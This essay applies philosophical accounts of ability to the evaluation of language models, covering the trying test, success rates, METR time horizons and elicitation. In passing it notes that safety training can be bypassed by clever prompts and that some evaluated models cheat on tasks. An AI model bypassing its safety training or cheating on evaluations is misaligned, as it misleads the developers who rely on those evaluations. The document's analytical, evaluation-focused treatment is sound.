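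The analysis therefore has to exclude entering 37 from the available actions, although the system clearly can enter 37. Mandelkern and colleagues do this by making availability depend on the goal X that the sentence mentions. An action is typically available if the agent could reasonably choose it in order to do X or not do X, which requires knowing that the action is a way of doing so. Entering 37 is unavailable when the question is whether the system can open the safe, because the system doesn't know that 37 opens it. The same action becomes available if the question is whether the system can enter 37, since it knows that entering 37 is a way of doing that. With unlimited tries, entering the codes in order is available as a way of opening the safe, provided the system knows that this will work.

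The knowledge requirement can be read subjectively, so that only what the agent knows about her situation counts, or objectively, so that all the relevant facts count. On the objective reading, a bystander who knows the code can truly say "It can open the safe; it just has to enter 37". The distinction resembles Schwarz's between transparent and effective ability, but the objective reading requires more than a possible success. Suppose Susie plays against Smith, an expert, with darts that are heavier than either of them realises. An onlooker can truly say that Smith is able to hit the bullseye and just has to compensate for the weight. The same remark about Susie isn't clearly true, because nothing she could try would definitely get the dart there. Similarly, a program that can only press keys at random might open the safe, but it can't select a code and enter it, so the analysis doesn't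 count it as able to open the safe on either reading.

Because availability depends on the goal mentioned, a speaker can change the verdict by mentioning particular codes. She might argue that the system can enter 00, 01, and so on up to 99, that one of these codes opens the safe, and that the system can therefore open the safe. Mandelkern and colleagues accept this argument as valid and think a listener who had denied the ability could reasonably take the denial back. In their view, mentioning individual codes makes entering them available. But the argument gives the system no information about which code to enter, and stating it leaves the safe just as secure. This is a good reason to specify the reading before drawing any conclusion about security.

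The account adds that S has a general ability to do X if, in a suitable proportion of normal situations, an available action would lead to X. The basketball player Stephen Curry can make a certain kind of difficult shot in this sense even if he misses half the time. Someone holding a vase wrapped in bubble wrap can't break it now but can break it in general, so Mandelkern and colleagues can handle masks, such as the bubble wrap, without appealing to dispositions.

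Mandelkern and colleagues use the same distinction to answer Kenny's argument about the pack of cards. In the closest world where someone tries to draw a card, she draws one particular card, which is either red or black. So if she can draw a red or black card on a particular occasion, then she can draw a red one or she can draw a black one. Mandelkern and colleagues accept this but add that there may be no fact about which she can draw. The inference fails for general abilities, because she may be able to draw a red or black card in most normal situations without being able to draw a red card in most of them or a black card in most of them.

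### Whether the agent can try

The act conditional analysis was supposed to handle Lehrer's example easily. Someone with such a strong phobia could not reasonably decide to take a sweet, so taking one is not available to him. Kittle replies that a person can have a phobia without knowing it. Such a person could reasonably decide to take a sweet and then be unable to try. The analysis wrongly implies that he can take one. Mandelkern and colleagues could answer that taking a sweet is unavailable once the description of his situation includes the phobia. But the phobia makes taking a sweet unavailable only because it stops him from trying.

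Kittle thinks that every plausible analysis based on trying will run into this problem. Defenders of these analyses usually hold that trying is simply acting, in the sense of doing whatever one takes to be needed, rather than a separate event before the action. Asking whether the man can try then amounts to asking whether he can act, which is what the analysis was meant to explain. Moore's version with "chose" does better because choosing is only one kind of action, so a defender could give a separate account of the ability to choose.

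According to Kittle, the act conditional analysis also resembles one Roderick Chisholm proposed in 1967. Chisholm added the condition that no sufficient cause already prevents the agent from trying. In Kittle's counterexample, Kasumi doesn't know she is in a prize draw for a car. There is a 0.01% chance that someone will phone her at 1:05 to say she has won. If she tried to claim the car at 1:06, she would get it, and nothing that has happened by 1:00 rules out her trying. But before the call, it isn't in her power to claim the car.

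Kittle puts the general problem as a dilemma. If the extra condition fails to capture what it takes to be able to try, there will be more counterexamples like Lehrer's. If it succeeds, it already explains what it is to be able to act, and the conditional is unnecessary. Mandelkern and colleagues say they want to elucidate ability sentences, not reduce them to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards their proposal as incomplete for this reason. An incomplete account can still be useful. Someone who already knows which keys the system can press can use the analysis to work out whether it can open the safe, though not to find out which keys it can press.

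Kittle also objects to the appeal to normal situations. An army officer who asks whether a bridge can hold a company marching in step is asking about conditions that are clearly abnormal. Kittle thinks the speaker's intentions determine which circumstances count, and that calling those circumstances normal explains nothing.

Kittle's remaining objection concerns things that can't try. Mandelkern and colleagues look for an implicit agent, such as the person operating a lift. Kittle replies that an asteroid heading for the Earth can cause a mass extinction, although it has no operator and there may be nothing anyone could try that would make it do so.

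## The trying test applied to language models

Harding and Sharadin base their analysis of what language models can do on trying, although it isn't clear that a language model can try to do anything. In their thin sense of the word, which requires no will or intention, a model tries to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. They reach this analysis by setting three requirements for any account of what models can do and rejecting a simpler account that fails one of them.

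### Three demands

One requirement for having an ability is reliability. Harding and Sharadin describe a system called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token (the unit of text a language model reads and writes) at random, with every token equally likely. Like Schwarz's program that prints random text, it could by luck produce anything a language model could, but Harding and Sharadin think it has very few abilities. An account of ability should therefore treat success across many queries as better evidence than one success. The reliability required depends on the ability. For hate speech, a single situation in which the model produces it may be a cause for concern.

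An account should also separate competence from performance, a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965. Competence is an underlying capacity, and performance is what a person or system does on some occasion. An expert who can recognise forged Ming vases keeps that competence in a badly lit room, even if she performs poorly there. A model's score likewise changes with the wording of the prompt, the sampling procedure and how software splits the text into tokens, while its parameters stay the same.

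The last requirement is that accidental successes should not count. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever she asks, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct but is no evidence that it can add. The same is true if she asks for a random number between 50 and 60 and the model happens to pick 57. The vase expert could also classify every vase correctly by remembering the labels from an earlier visit, or by picking out the vases in the worst condition if those happened to be the forgeries.

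Harding and Sharadin think that people who work on machine learning mostly hold a simple account, on which a model can do X if and only if it reliably does X across queries under some set of background conditions. This adds a reliability requirement to the permissive view. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses an even weaker definition, which counts a question as within a model's reach if the model's chance of answering it correctly in one attempt exceeds a small threshold, typically between one in 1,000 and one in 100. A system that guesses once at the safe that locks for good has a chance of exactly one in 100, so it would have the ability at the lower threshold but not at the higher one.

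The simple account meets the demands for reliability and for separating competence from performance, but it counts coincidental success as ability. If each prompt contains the answer to its addition problem, a model that repeats the answer will always be right, and the account will imply that the model can add.

### The analysis and the protocol

Harding and Sharadin keep the search for suitable background conditions and add a conditional. On their analysis, a model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, this conditional holds reliably across queries: if the output is best explained by its being directed at X, then the model succeeds in doing X. They apply this analysis only after defining what counts as a query and as success.

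If an output is directed at X, that explanation also predicts what the model will do with other inputs. A model that answers 57 because it is adding 23 and 34 should give a different answer when the user changes 23 to 24, and should still answer 57 when she asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". The trying test is therefore behavioural and has two conditions. The output must change when someone changes the input in a way that is relevant to X, and it must stay the same when the change is irrelevant. For addition, changing a number is relevant and rewording the question is not. The output does not have to be right, so a model can try and fail.

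Both accidental answers of 57 fail this test. The model that was told to output 57 would do so even if the question were 24 + 34. The model that was told to pick a random number would probably pick a different one if the user wrote "plus" instead of "+". An evaluator can test the rival explanations in the same way, for instance by changing the 57 in the instruction to another number and checking whether the model outputs the new number.

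The evaluation protocol has five steps:

1. Fix what counts as a query and as success, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out the next two steps for each of them.
3. Run every query through the model.
4. Test each output for trying, with a test registered in advance, and throw out the outputs that fail.
5. Conclude that the model can do X if it reliably succeeds on the remaining queries in at least one set of background conditions. Otherwise conclude that it can't.

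Harding and Sharadin use the distinction between trying and succeeding to explain why different prompts help. Putting solved examples before a question helps partly by showing the model which task to try. Asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries.

### An invented example

In this invented example, an evaluator gives a model 200 pairs of two-digit numbers to add, and decides in advance that reliable success means getting at least 95% right. She uses one prompt that contains only the question and another that also prints the correct sum above it as an answer key. To test for trying, she changes a number in the question without changing the key, and separately rewords the question.

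| | Question alone | Question with answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 200 | 130 (65%) | 199 (99.5%) |
| Outputs that pass the test of trying | 125 | 10 |
| Right answers among those that pass | 121 (96.8%) | 9 (90%) |

By the protocol, the model can add, even though its raw accuracy is low without the answer key. When the evaluator gave it the question alone, 75 outputs failed the test of trying. Some were remarks about the numbers, and nine were right answers that changed when she reworded the question. With all 75 excluded, the model's success rate is 96.8%. When she included the answer key, 190 of the 199 right answers were copied from it and stayed the same when she changed the question. If she had used only that prompt, under the protocol her results would have counted against the ability, despite the nearly perfect score.

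That verdict would have rested on ten outputs, which is far too few. A single mistake gives a success rate of 90%, below her threshold. A model that is right 97% of the time when it tries has about a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in ten attempts, and one that is right only 75% of the time has about a 6% chance of making none. Harding and Sharadin therefore say that the evidence is better the more queries the model tries. They warn against claims about a model that tries only a very narrow range of queries, and suggest adding a success condition on its internal states in such cases.

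Even a large number of remaining outputs can mislead, because they are not a random sample. Suppose a model adds correctly when no carry is needed, as in about 110 of 200 randomly chosen pairs, and answers at random otherwise. The random answers will change when the evaluator rewords the question, so she will throw those queries out. The model will then be right on every remaining query, and the protocol will count it as able to add two-digit numbers, although it can't do nearly half of the sums. To notice this, the evaluator has to compare the queries she threw out with the ones she kept.

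### Shortcuts and memorised answers

Machine learning models have often given right answers for the wrong reasons. Harding and Sharadin cite 2019 work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model that scored highly on tests of whether some premises entail a conclusion. Three simple rules about the form of the sentences largely explained the scores. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, so "The doctor saw the lawyer" would entail "The lawyer saw the doctor". BERT did worse on examples the researchers wrote to make the rules give wrong answers.

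In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised the Tübingen dataset of causes and effects, so its correct answers on that dataset were weak evidence that it could reason about causes.

These models are old, but evaluators still face the same problem. In a preliminary evaluation of moral reasoning, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) checked whether they were measuring reasoning or format. They looked at the output format, the framing of the question, and whether the source text mattered at all. These checks resemble the trying test, since the answer should depend on the source text and not on the format.

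The test of trying detects memorisation only if the evaluator changes the input to something the model has not memorised. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, imagine two systems that predict how far an object will fall in a given time. LOOK-UP retrieves stored observations and is right on 83% of the inputs in an assessment. EQUATION calculates the distance from Newton's laws but ignores air resistance, and is right on 76%. Chen and colleagues point out that which system understands falling objects better depends on whether success constitutes understanding or is only evidence of it. LOOK-UP would pass the test of trying if the evaluator only changed one stored time to another, but would fail if she asked about a time it had no entry for.

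Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, deny that a model relying on a giant table is competent at addition, because it couldn't deal with new sums. Harding and Sharadin say that someone who had memorised every Ming vase could fairly be said to be able to detect forgeries. A table of 8,100 sums would cover all two-digit addition, leaving no unfamiliar sums to test. By Harding and Sharadin's reasoning, a model with this table can add two-digit numbers. The two positions are compatible if Millière and Rathkopf mean addition in general, since the table is useless for three-digit numbers.

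Harding and Sharadin also allow that a model can have an ability in one setting without having it in general. For example, a model that has memorised the answer to every question it will be asked in some deployment has the ability in that deployment. Similarly, an auctioneer can safely employ the expert if the auctioneer only sells vases that the expert has seen before.

### Failure despite competence

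Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives an example from psychology. Infants drop their toys without seeming to worry about gravity, but this may be because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that unsupported objects fall. When researchers showed them objects that appeared to float, they stared longer than they did at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised.

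Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the syntax. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

Firestone proposes giving machines human limitations, giving humans machine limitations, or choosing a suitable task for each. Zhou and Firestone, for example, showed people noise patterns that image classifiers had confidently labelled as familiar objects such as a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose from the labels available to the classifiers, they picked the classifiers' answers more often than chance would predict. Other differences between people and machines seemed to be real. Kim and colleagues trained nine image classifiers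 to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine performed at or near chance, although they learned many related tasks easily. Firestone could not explain this failure by limits on acuity or on the available answers.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily question whether a language model's success shows competence, but rarely whether its failure shows a lack of competence. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, a definition that doesn't assume a model has knowledge in the human sense.

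Part of the difficulty may come from the form of the task. Hu and Frank tested whether models were sensitive to grammar by asking which of two sentences was better, for example "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences, which often produced better results. Similarly, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model that can't answer a test about false beliefs in the required format may still give the right answer a higher probability.

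In another case, humans appeared to do better than models on sentences with several nested clauses. But the humans had received instructions and training for the task, and the models had not. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompts, the models did as well as the humans or better.

A model may also fail because it can do too little computation before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat an internal step many times before answering. The model had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few steps its leading answer was "jars", but with more steps it changed to the correct answer, "glow sticks".

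Harding and Sharadin's analysis handles all these cases because it requires only one suitable set of background conditions. It also implies that a fair comparison between two models may require a different prompt for each. An evaluator could choose a prompt that gives one model the answers, but she would have to discard any outputs that merely repeated them.

The analysis agrees less well with Millière and Rathkopf when the obstacle is inside the model. Nanda and colleagues trained small networks to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The networks formed a general mechanism for the task, but memorised answers interfered with it until later training removed them. On Millière and Rathkopf's view, the networks already had the competence while the interference lasted. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its parameters and architecture, so removing the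 memorised answers produces a different model. On their analysis, the earlier network lacked the ability if it tried and failed under every set of background conditions. The competence is relevant to a developer who wants to know what a model might do after a little more training, but someone using the model as it is can ignore it.

### A model that never tries

Developers often train models on people's preferences between pairs of outputs, partly to stop them from producing harmful material. Harding and Sharadin think this training mostly affects how often a model tries to do something, and rarely affects whether it would succeed. One of their reasons is that it updates the parameters far fewer times than earlier training. Further training can also easily undo its effects, and a clever prompt can bypass them. A model may therefore keep the ability to write hate speech while almost never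 writing any. In such cases, Harding and Sharadin recommend also reporting the model's propensity to try. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that propensities still lack a simple formal model like the one that relates ability to task difficulty.

Suppose, however, that the training worked perfectly and no prompt could ever get the model to try to write hate speech. Harding and Sharadin accept that the model would seem to have lost the ability. But it might still be true that the model would write hate speech if it tried, just as Lehrer's man would take a red sweet if he chose to. They are unsure whether the conditional has a definite truth value, because their notion of trying is so minimal. The protocol can't settle the question either, since the evaluator would throw out every output and have no success rate to calculate.

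Harding and Sharadin suggest that the act conditional analysis of Mandelkern and colleagues could solve the problem, because it requires a practically available action that would typically lead to hate speech. For a model that produces only text, Harding and Sharadin measure an action's availability by how likely the model is to produce text that would carry it out. The perfectly trained model is very unlikely to produce any such text, so on this analysis it lacks the ability to produce hate speech.

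This is the right result, but it makes ability depend on propensity, which the analysis was supposed to keep separate. The dependence is limited because the action only has to be available under some set of background conditions. A model that normally refuses but complies when someone uses a certain prompt still has the ability. The case is less clear if the most effective prompt works once in 1,000 runs. Harding and Sharadin treat availability as a matter of degree and set no minimum, but a developer would surely want to know about a model that produced dangerous material at that rate.

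An evaluator also can't easily tell a perfectly trained model from one whose weakness nobody has found. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) points out that failing to elicit a capability with one prompt doesn't show that another prompt would fail. The protocol's negative verdict applies to every set of background conditions, but the evaluator has tested only a few.

### Choosing the explanation

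A critic might say that "best explained by" lets the evaluator choose the verdict. If she wants a model to pass, she can attribute its failures to some other goal and discard them. Harding and Sharadin partly answer this by requiring her to register the test of trying in advance. This stops her from changing the test after seeing the results, but it doesn't determine which test she should register.

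The model that adds each column correctly but never carries answers 75 when given 38 + 47. It would answer 76 if 38 became 39, and it would still answer 75 if someone reworded the question, so it passes the test of trying. But it gets only 55% of all two-digit sums right, so the protocol implies that it can't add. However, Harding and Sharadin also say that one explanation is better than another if it more accurately predicts what the model would do in other circumstances. "Adding without carrying" predicts the model's answers perfectly, unlike "adding". By that standard the model never tries to add, so there are no attempts from which to calculate a success rate.

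The same problem arises for any systematic mistake, because a rule that includes the mistake will always predict the outputs better than a rule for doing the task correctly. Harding and Sharadin clearly want to allow for failed attempts. They therefore need to restrict which rival explanations count, but the behavioural test does this only by not considering rival explanations at all.

The test can also be too strict. A system that guesses the safe's code at random will usually enter a different code if someone rewords the request, so its guesses fail the test. Yet most people would say that it was trying to open the safe but probably wouldn't succeed. A system that enters the codes in order passes the test, because it responds the same way to different wordings and would change its procedure if the lock took three digits. With unlimited attempts, it can open the safe.

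Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test doesn't suit every ability. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input may be relevant. They also accept that two abilities can produce the same behaviour in all circumstances, and that the best explanation may then depend on what happens inside the model. But Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find a mechanism in a network that contributes little to what the network does. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that understanding a language model requires analysing its behaviour in context, much as understanding a brain does.

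Schwarz raises a different objection to conditional accounts in general in *An argument against conditional accounts of ability* (2024). He describes two people who could each do something that would amount to saving some miners, though neither has saving them as an option. The conditional analysis implies that only one of them can save the miners, and Schwarz thinks there is no useful sense of "can" in which that is true. Two models that don't know a safe's code could differ in the same way if one always guessed 37 and the other always guessed 36. Harding and Sharadin could test both models on many safes with different codes, and neither would succeed reliably. But if the models will only ever face one safe, and its code is 37, Harding and Sharadin would have to say that one model can open it and the other can't, a distinction the safe's owner would probably find useful.

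## Third view: the agent succeeds often enough

Harding and Sharadin require a model to succeed reliably when it tries, but they don't say how often it must succeed to count as reliable. The philosopher Romy Jaster makes this requirement central to her account of ability. In *Agents' Abilities* (2020), she proposes that S can do X if and only if S does X in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which S intends to do X.

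Jaster's success view keeps the permissive view's idea that context determines which possible situations are relevant, but like the conditional analysis, it counts only those in which the agent has the right aim. The agent must succeed in enough of these situations, so a single success rarely shows an ability and a single failure doesn't disprove one. Austin's golfer missed a short putt, but she still has the general ability to hole short putts because she would hole most of them.

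The proportion is v = P/I, where I is the size of the set of relevant situations in which S intends to do X, and P is the size of the set of those in which S also does X. Jaster calls v the agent's modal success rate and distinguishes it from the agent's track record, the proportion of her actual attempts that succeeded. Someone who has thrown one dart in her life and hit the bullseye has a perfect track record, but her modal success rate may be very low. A model's test score is a track record, so it is only evidence of how the model would do on other occasions.

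Jaster writes "intends" instead of "tries" to avoid a regress. If trying is itself an action, the view would have to explain the ability to try by how often someone succeeds when she tries to try. An intention is not an action, so it doesn't raise this problem. The ratio also applies to Betty, who is in a coma. If the speaker holds the coma fixed, there are no relevant situations in which Betty intends to raise her arm, so I is zero, there is no sufficiently high proportion, and she lacks the ability. The same reasoning would apply to Harding and Sharadin's perfectly trained model, which never aims at hate speech under any prompt, provided that a model can have something like an intention.

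Some people can do a thing only when they intend something else. Jaster describes Ela, who always fails when she intends to do a handstand against a wall, but ends up in a perfect handstand when she intends to put her hands on the ground and kick her feet through the wall. Jaster recognises a weaker sense of ability to cover such cases, in which an agent can do X if some intention leads to X often enough and doing X in response to that intention counts as a success. Ela can do a handstand in this sense, though she can't do one on request.

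The weaker sense raises a familiar problem in the example of the safe that locks for good. If the speaker holds the code fixed at 37, a system that doesn't know the code still has the ability in this sense, because it succeeds whenever it intends to enter 37. In the stronger sense, the relevant intention is to open the safe, and a system that guesses the code will rarely succeed.

### Degrees and thresholds

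Because the success rate can take any value from 0 to 1, the view explains how one person can be better at something than another. Jaster distinguishes two ways of being better. A more reliable archer hits the target in more of the relevant situations, while a pianist may achieve more than another by playing the same piece with more feeling or fewer mistakes. She combines the two in the formula SR = (m × R) + (n × A). R is reliability, and A is the average quality of the performances, counting a failure to perform at all as 0. The weights m and n depend on what the speaker cares about.

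If one pianist gets through a piece in 90% of situations but plays it poorly, at a quality of 0.4, and another gets through it in only 50%, at a quality of 0.9, their average qualities over all situations are 0.36 and 0.45. The first pianist is better if only reliability counts, but the second is better if only average quality does. With equal weights the first wins easily, partly because the formula counts failures twice, since they lower both reliability (R) and average quality (A). Jaster offers the formula only as a toy model. She also notes that the average isn't always what matters, since people sometimes judge a performer by her best performance or a doctor by her worst.

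A speaker needs a threshold for saying that someone simply can do something, and Jaster holds that the speaker's context sets it. Suppose the system at the safe with unlimited tries enters a different code each time until someone interrupts it. If all 100 codes are equally likely, it has a 50% chance of opening the safe in 50 tries and an 80% chance in 80. A thief who is happy with an even chance could say that the system can open the safe in 50 tries. A locksmith who has to promise a customer that the door will open would probably want more than 80. The owner may think that even five tries are too many to allow.

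These people can agree on all the figures and still disagree about whether the system "can" open the safe. This seems to match how people talk, but it means that a listener learns little from hearing only that a system can do something, unless she knows the threshold.

She also needs to know which situations the speaker has in mind. The 50% figure depends on letting the code vary and giving each code the same weight. If the speaker holds the code fixed at 37 and the system counts up from 00, it reaches the right code on its 38th try, so its success rate is 0% for any limit up to 37 tries and 100% for any higher limit. If the owner probably chose the last two digits of a birth year, and the system starts with those, it succeeds more often than the number of tries suggests. A threshold above 50% gives Kenny's verdicts about drawing a red or a black card on request, but at 50% or below the person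 would have both abilities.

### Lucky success

Susie, the child at the dartboard, might hit the bullseye by luck. Everyone agrees that one hit wouldn't give her the general ability to hit bullseyes. Many philosophers also deny that she was able to hit it on that particular throw, because she didn't really control where the dart went. Kikkert (2022) discusses related accounts, on which a success counts as an exercise of ability only if the agent would also succeed in nearby possible cases. Susie would usually miss in those cases.

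Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, argues that, for specific abilities, if someone tries to do something and succeeds, she was able to do it. His evidence is how people judge the chances that someone has an ability. Susie hits the bullseye about once in every thousand throws, and she will throw again at 3 pm. Mandelkern finds it clearly true that she might be able to hit the bullseye then, and he puts the chance that she will be able to at 0.1%. Similarly, if Ludwig would have a 20% chance of playing Beethoven's Hammerklavier sonata without an error, there is a 20% chance that he can.

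Theories that require control appear to get these figures wrong. We are certain that Susie lacks control over whether she hits the bullseye, so if ability required control, we should assign zero probability to her being able to hit it. A theory that requires a success rate well above 0.1% has the same problem, and Mandelkern names Jaster's theory as one of his targets.

Mandelkern checks whether people who give these answers are instead estimating the chance that Susie *will* hit the bullseye, using examples in which the two chances differ. If there is only a 50% chance that she will throw at all, the chance that she will hit the bullseye falls to 0.05%, but the chance that she can hit it still seems to be 0.1%. If the coach has a 20% chance of putting Ginger on the court, there is a 2% chance that she will make the free throw and a 10% chance that she can. The same pattern holds for machines.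 If a lift's cord has a 30% chance of snapping under 3,000 pounds, there is intuitively a 70% chance that the lift can carry that load.

In all these examples, the chance that someone can do a thing equals the chance that she would succeed if she tried, as the conditional analysis predicts. The chance that she can do it is also never lower than the chance that she will try and succeed. Mandelkern's principle explains this, because a statement can't be more probable than something it entails.

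The figures are Mandelkern's own intuitions. He says they match his informal polling, and for some examples he also asked speakers of Hindi and French. Experiments on luck offer only indirect evidence. *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action* (Pavese, Henne and Beddor 2023) reports that people are less willing to credit someone with know-how or intentional action when luck affects what she knows. *Luck and Intentional Action* finds that when people deny that someone brought about a lucky outcome intentionally, they also deny that it happened because she wanted it. But a person could accept both findings and still say that Susie was able to hit the bullseye, since she might have been able to hit it without doing so intentionally. A better test of Mandelkern's argument would be to ask many ordinary speakers how likely it is that Susie can hit the bullseye.

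Even if his figures are right, they weaken the success view less than he suggests. For what Jaster calls particular abilities, the speaker holds fixed every fact about the situation. If earlier events determine what happens, only the actual situation is then relevant, and the success rate is either 0% or 100%. Someone who jumps a fence by a fluke was able to jump it in this sense, even if she could never do it again. A person who doesn't know exactly how Susie will throw can therefore think there is a 0.1% chance that she has the ability. To get the same answer when Susie may not throw at all, the speaker has to hold fixed everything except her motivation, which Jaster also allows. The threshold then matters mainly for general abilities, which Mandelkern's principle doesn't cover.

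In *Does Success Entail Ability?*, Boylan tries to explain why people are drawn to both sides. He thinks that after a lucky bullseye, one has to concede that the player was able to hit it. It also sounds contradictory to say "I can't hit the bullseye on this throw, but I will." But before the throw, "I can hit the bullseye" is a strong claim, and a small chance of success doesn't make it true. Boylan imagines a player who is certain to hit the board but has little control over where. If someone divides the board into a million numbered regions, the dart will land in one of them. If success entailed ability, there would be a particular region that the player can hit on this throw, and Boylan thinks claiming that ability would be an incredible boast.

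His solution is that a sentence about ability can be neither true nor false. "S can do X" is true if S has some option that settles that S will do X, and false if every option settles that S won't. Otherwise it is indeterminate. Once the dart has landed, the result is settled, and it becomes true that the player was able to hit that spot.

Boylan's account explains why people say different things before and after a throw, but it ignores differences in the odds. Suppose the system at the safe will choose codes genuinely at random without repeating any, and its only options are to try to open the safe or leave it alone. With 100 tries, it can open the safe. Boylan's account makes it indeterminate whether the system can open the safe with one try, when the chance of success is 1%, and also with 99 tries, when the chance is 99%. Anyone deciding how many tries to allow would still need to know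 the success rate.

In *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, Santorio treats control as a presupposition, something speakers take for granted whether they affirm or deny a sentence. For example, someone who says "She has stopped smoking" or "She hasn't stopped smoking" takes for granted that she used to smoke. On Santorio's account, "Susie can hit the bullseye" means that it is possible for her to hit it, and presupposes roughly that some state of hers is causally sufficient for hitting it. If she could hit it only by luck, the presupposition fails, so both the sentence and its denial sound wrong.

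Mandelkern objects that questions about chance usually sound odd when they rest on a false presupposition. If Liam has never missed a rent payment, it makes little sense to ask how likely he is to miss another, and anyone who had to answer would say zero. But it makes sense to ask how likely Susie is to be able to hit the bullseye, and the answer isn't zero. Mandelkern directs this objection at Boylan too. Boylan could perhaps reply that people are estimating the chance that the sentence will turn out to have been true.

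Schwarz argues in *Santorio on being neither able nor unable* that no presupposition is needed, because his distinction between transparent and effective ability already explains the conflicting judgements. Suppose someone urgently needs what is in a safe and asks who is able to open it. Maisy, who doesn't know the combination and has little time to guess, can truthfully answer that she isn't. This example counts against Mandelkern's claim that no reading of "able" makes a lucky success impossible. Mandelkern could answer that Maisy is treating a small chance as no chance. In support of that answer, it would be strange for her to add "but I might open it" after saying there was no chance at all that she could.

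Mandelkern accepts that such cases have two readings but assigns them different chances. If one of ten buttons turns on a plane's autopilot and Jim doesn't know which, the chance that Jim can turn it on is 10% on one reading and 100% on the other, since he can certainly press the right button. For the safe that locks for good, the figures would be 1% and 100%. The act conditional analysis predicts both figures, but it also predicts others. If the system's options are to enter some code in the 00s, some code in the 10s, and so on, only one of these options could open the safe, with a probability of 10%. But nobody would say there is a 10% chance that the system can open the safe. Mandelkern regards this as a real challenge and suggests that speakers divide the options either as finely or as coarsely as they can.

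### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses an explicit threshold. It gives models tasks, mainly in software, and measures or estimates how long each would take a skilled human. It then fits a logistic curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer for humans. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve is at a 50% success rate. This length is the time a human would need, and the model may take much more or less.

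The curve can be written as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the probability of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b determines how steeply success falls. In December 2025 METR estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These two figures determine the curve. The odds of success rise from 1:1 at 50% to 4:1 at 80% when tasks become about 10.7 times shorter, so b is about 0.58.

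The same curve gives the horizon for any other threshold. If the tasks are another 10.7 times shorter, taking a human about two and a half minutes, the odds of success rise to 16 to one, or 94%. For a 95% success rate, the tasks have to take a human slightly under two minutes. The curve predicts a success rate of about 43% on tasks that take a human eight hours.

One model can therefore do tasks of nearly five hours, half an hour or two minutes, depending on the success rate required. The two-minute figure is the least certain, because success rates near 100% depend on rare failures, and a few badly designed tasks could change it considerably. All the figures depend on the choice of tasks and on what METR counts as success, including how it treats runs where a model cheats.

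METR has since revised its tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, although a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that it can't reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks.

A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time on average. The model may have an even chance on each task of that length, or it may solve half of them every time and the other half never. In Jaster's terms, its success rate across tasks of this kind is 50% either way, but its success rate on any one task could be anything from 0% to 100%. Someone who wants the model to do a particular job needs to know its success rate on that job.

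### Once or every time

The success rate an agent needs depends on how often it must succeed. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed is p^k. With p = 0.3 and k = 10, these chances are about 97% and 0.0006%, respectively.

A mathematician who wants a proof needs only one. Once somebody has checked it, the failed attempts matter only for the time and money spent on them. A company that uses a model to approve payments needs it to be right every time, or nearly. Over ten tries, a success rate of about 21% on each try gives the mathematician a 90% chance of at least one proof, but the company needs a rate of almost 99% to have a 90% chance that all ten decisions are right.

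These calculations assume that each try has the same chance of success, whatever happened on the others. Suppose a model always solves three in every ten problems in a set and never solves the rest. Its chance of solving a problem chosen at random is then 30%, whether it gets one try or ten. Repeated tries help only on problems that the model solves sometimes but not always. Someone also has to recognise the success. The safe's door opens when the system enters the right code, but someone has to find a correct proof among a thousand wrong ones before it is of much use.

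The research organisation Epoch AI reported results of both kinds in September 2026 on its FrontierMath Erdős set, a collection of 68 mathematical problems named after Paul Erdős. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (about 3%) within the fixed budget and reportedly solved five (about 7%) across all attempts. By almost any threshold, the model lacks the general ability to solve problems in this set. But a solution to one of the five is just as useful to a mathematician interested in that problem, however few of the others the model solved. Luck is also a poor explanation for a correct solution to a hard problem, as it was for Kenny's walk across Niagara Falls with a wheelbarrow.

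The five solutions are weaker evidence of how likely the model is to solve another problem from the set. If it had a 3% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, ten attempts at all 68 would solve about 18 of them on average. Solving only five after ten attempts at each would suggest that most of the problems were out of its reach, but solving five after two or three attempts at each would be roughly consistent with a 3% chance.

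## Fourth view: the agent knows how

On the fourth view, an agent can do X, in the sense that matters, only if she knows how to do X. A success rate measures how often she does X, whether or not she knows how. The view would explain why someone who opens a safe with a lucky guess doesn't seem able to open it in the way a locksmith is. But it needs an account of know-how, and philosophers disagree about whether know-how is itself a kind of ability or knowledge of a fact.

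### Ryle's arguments

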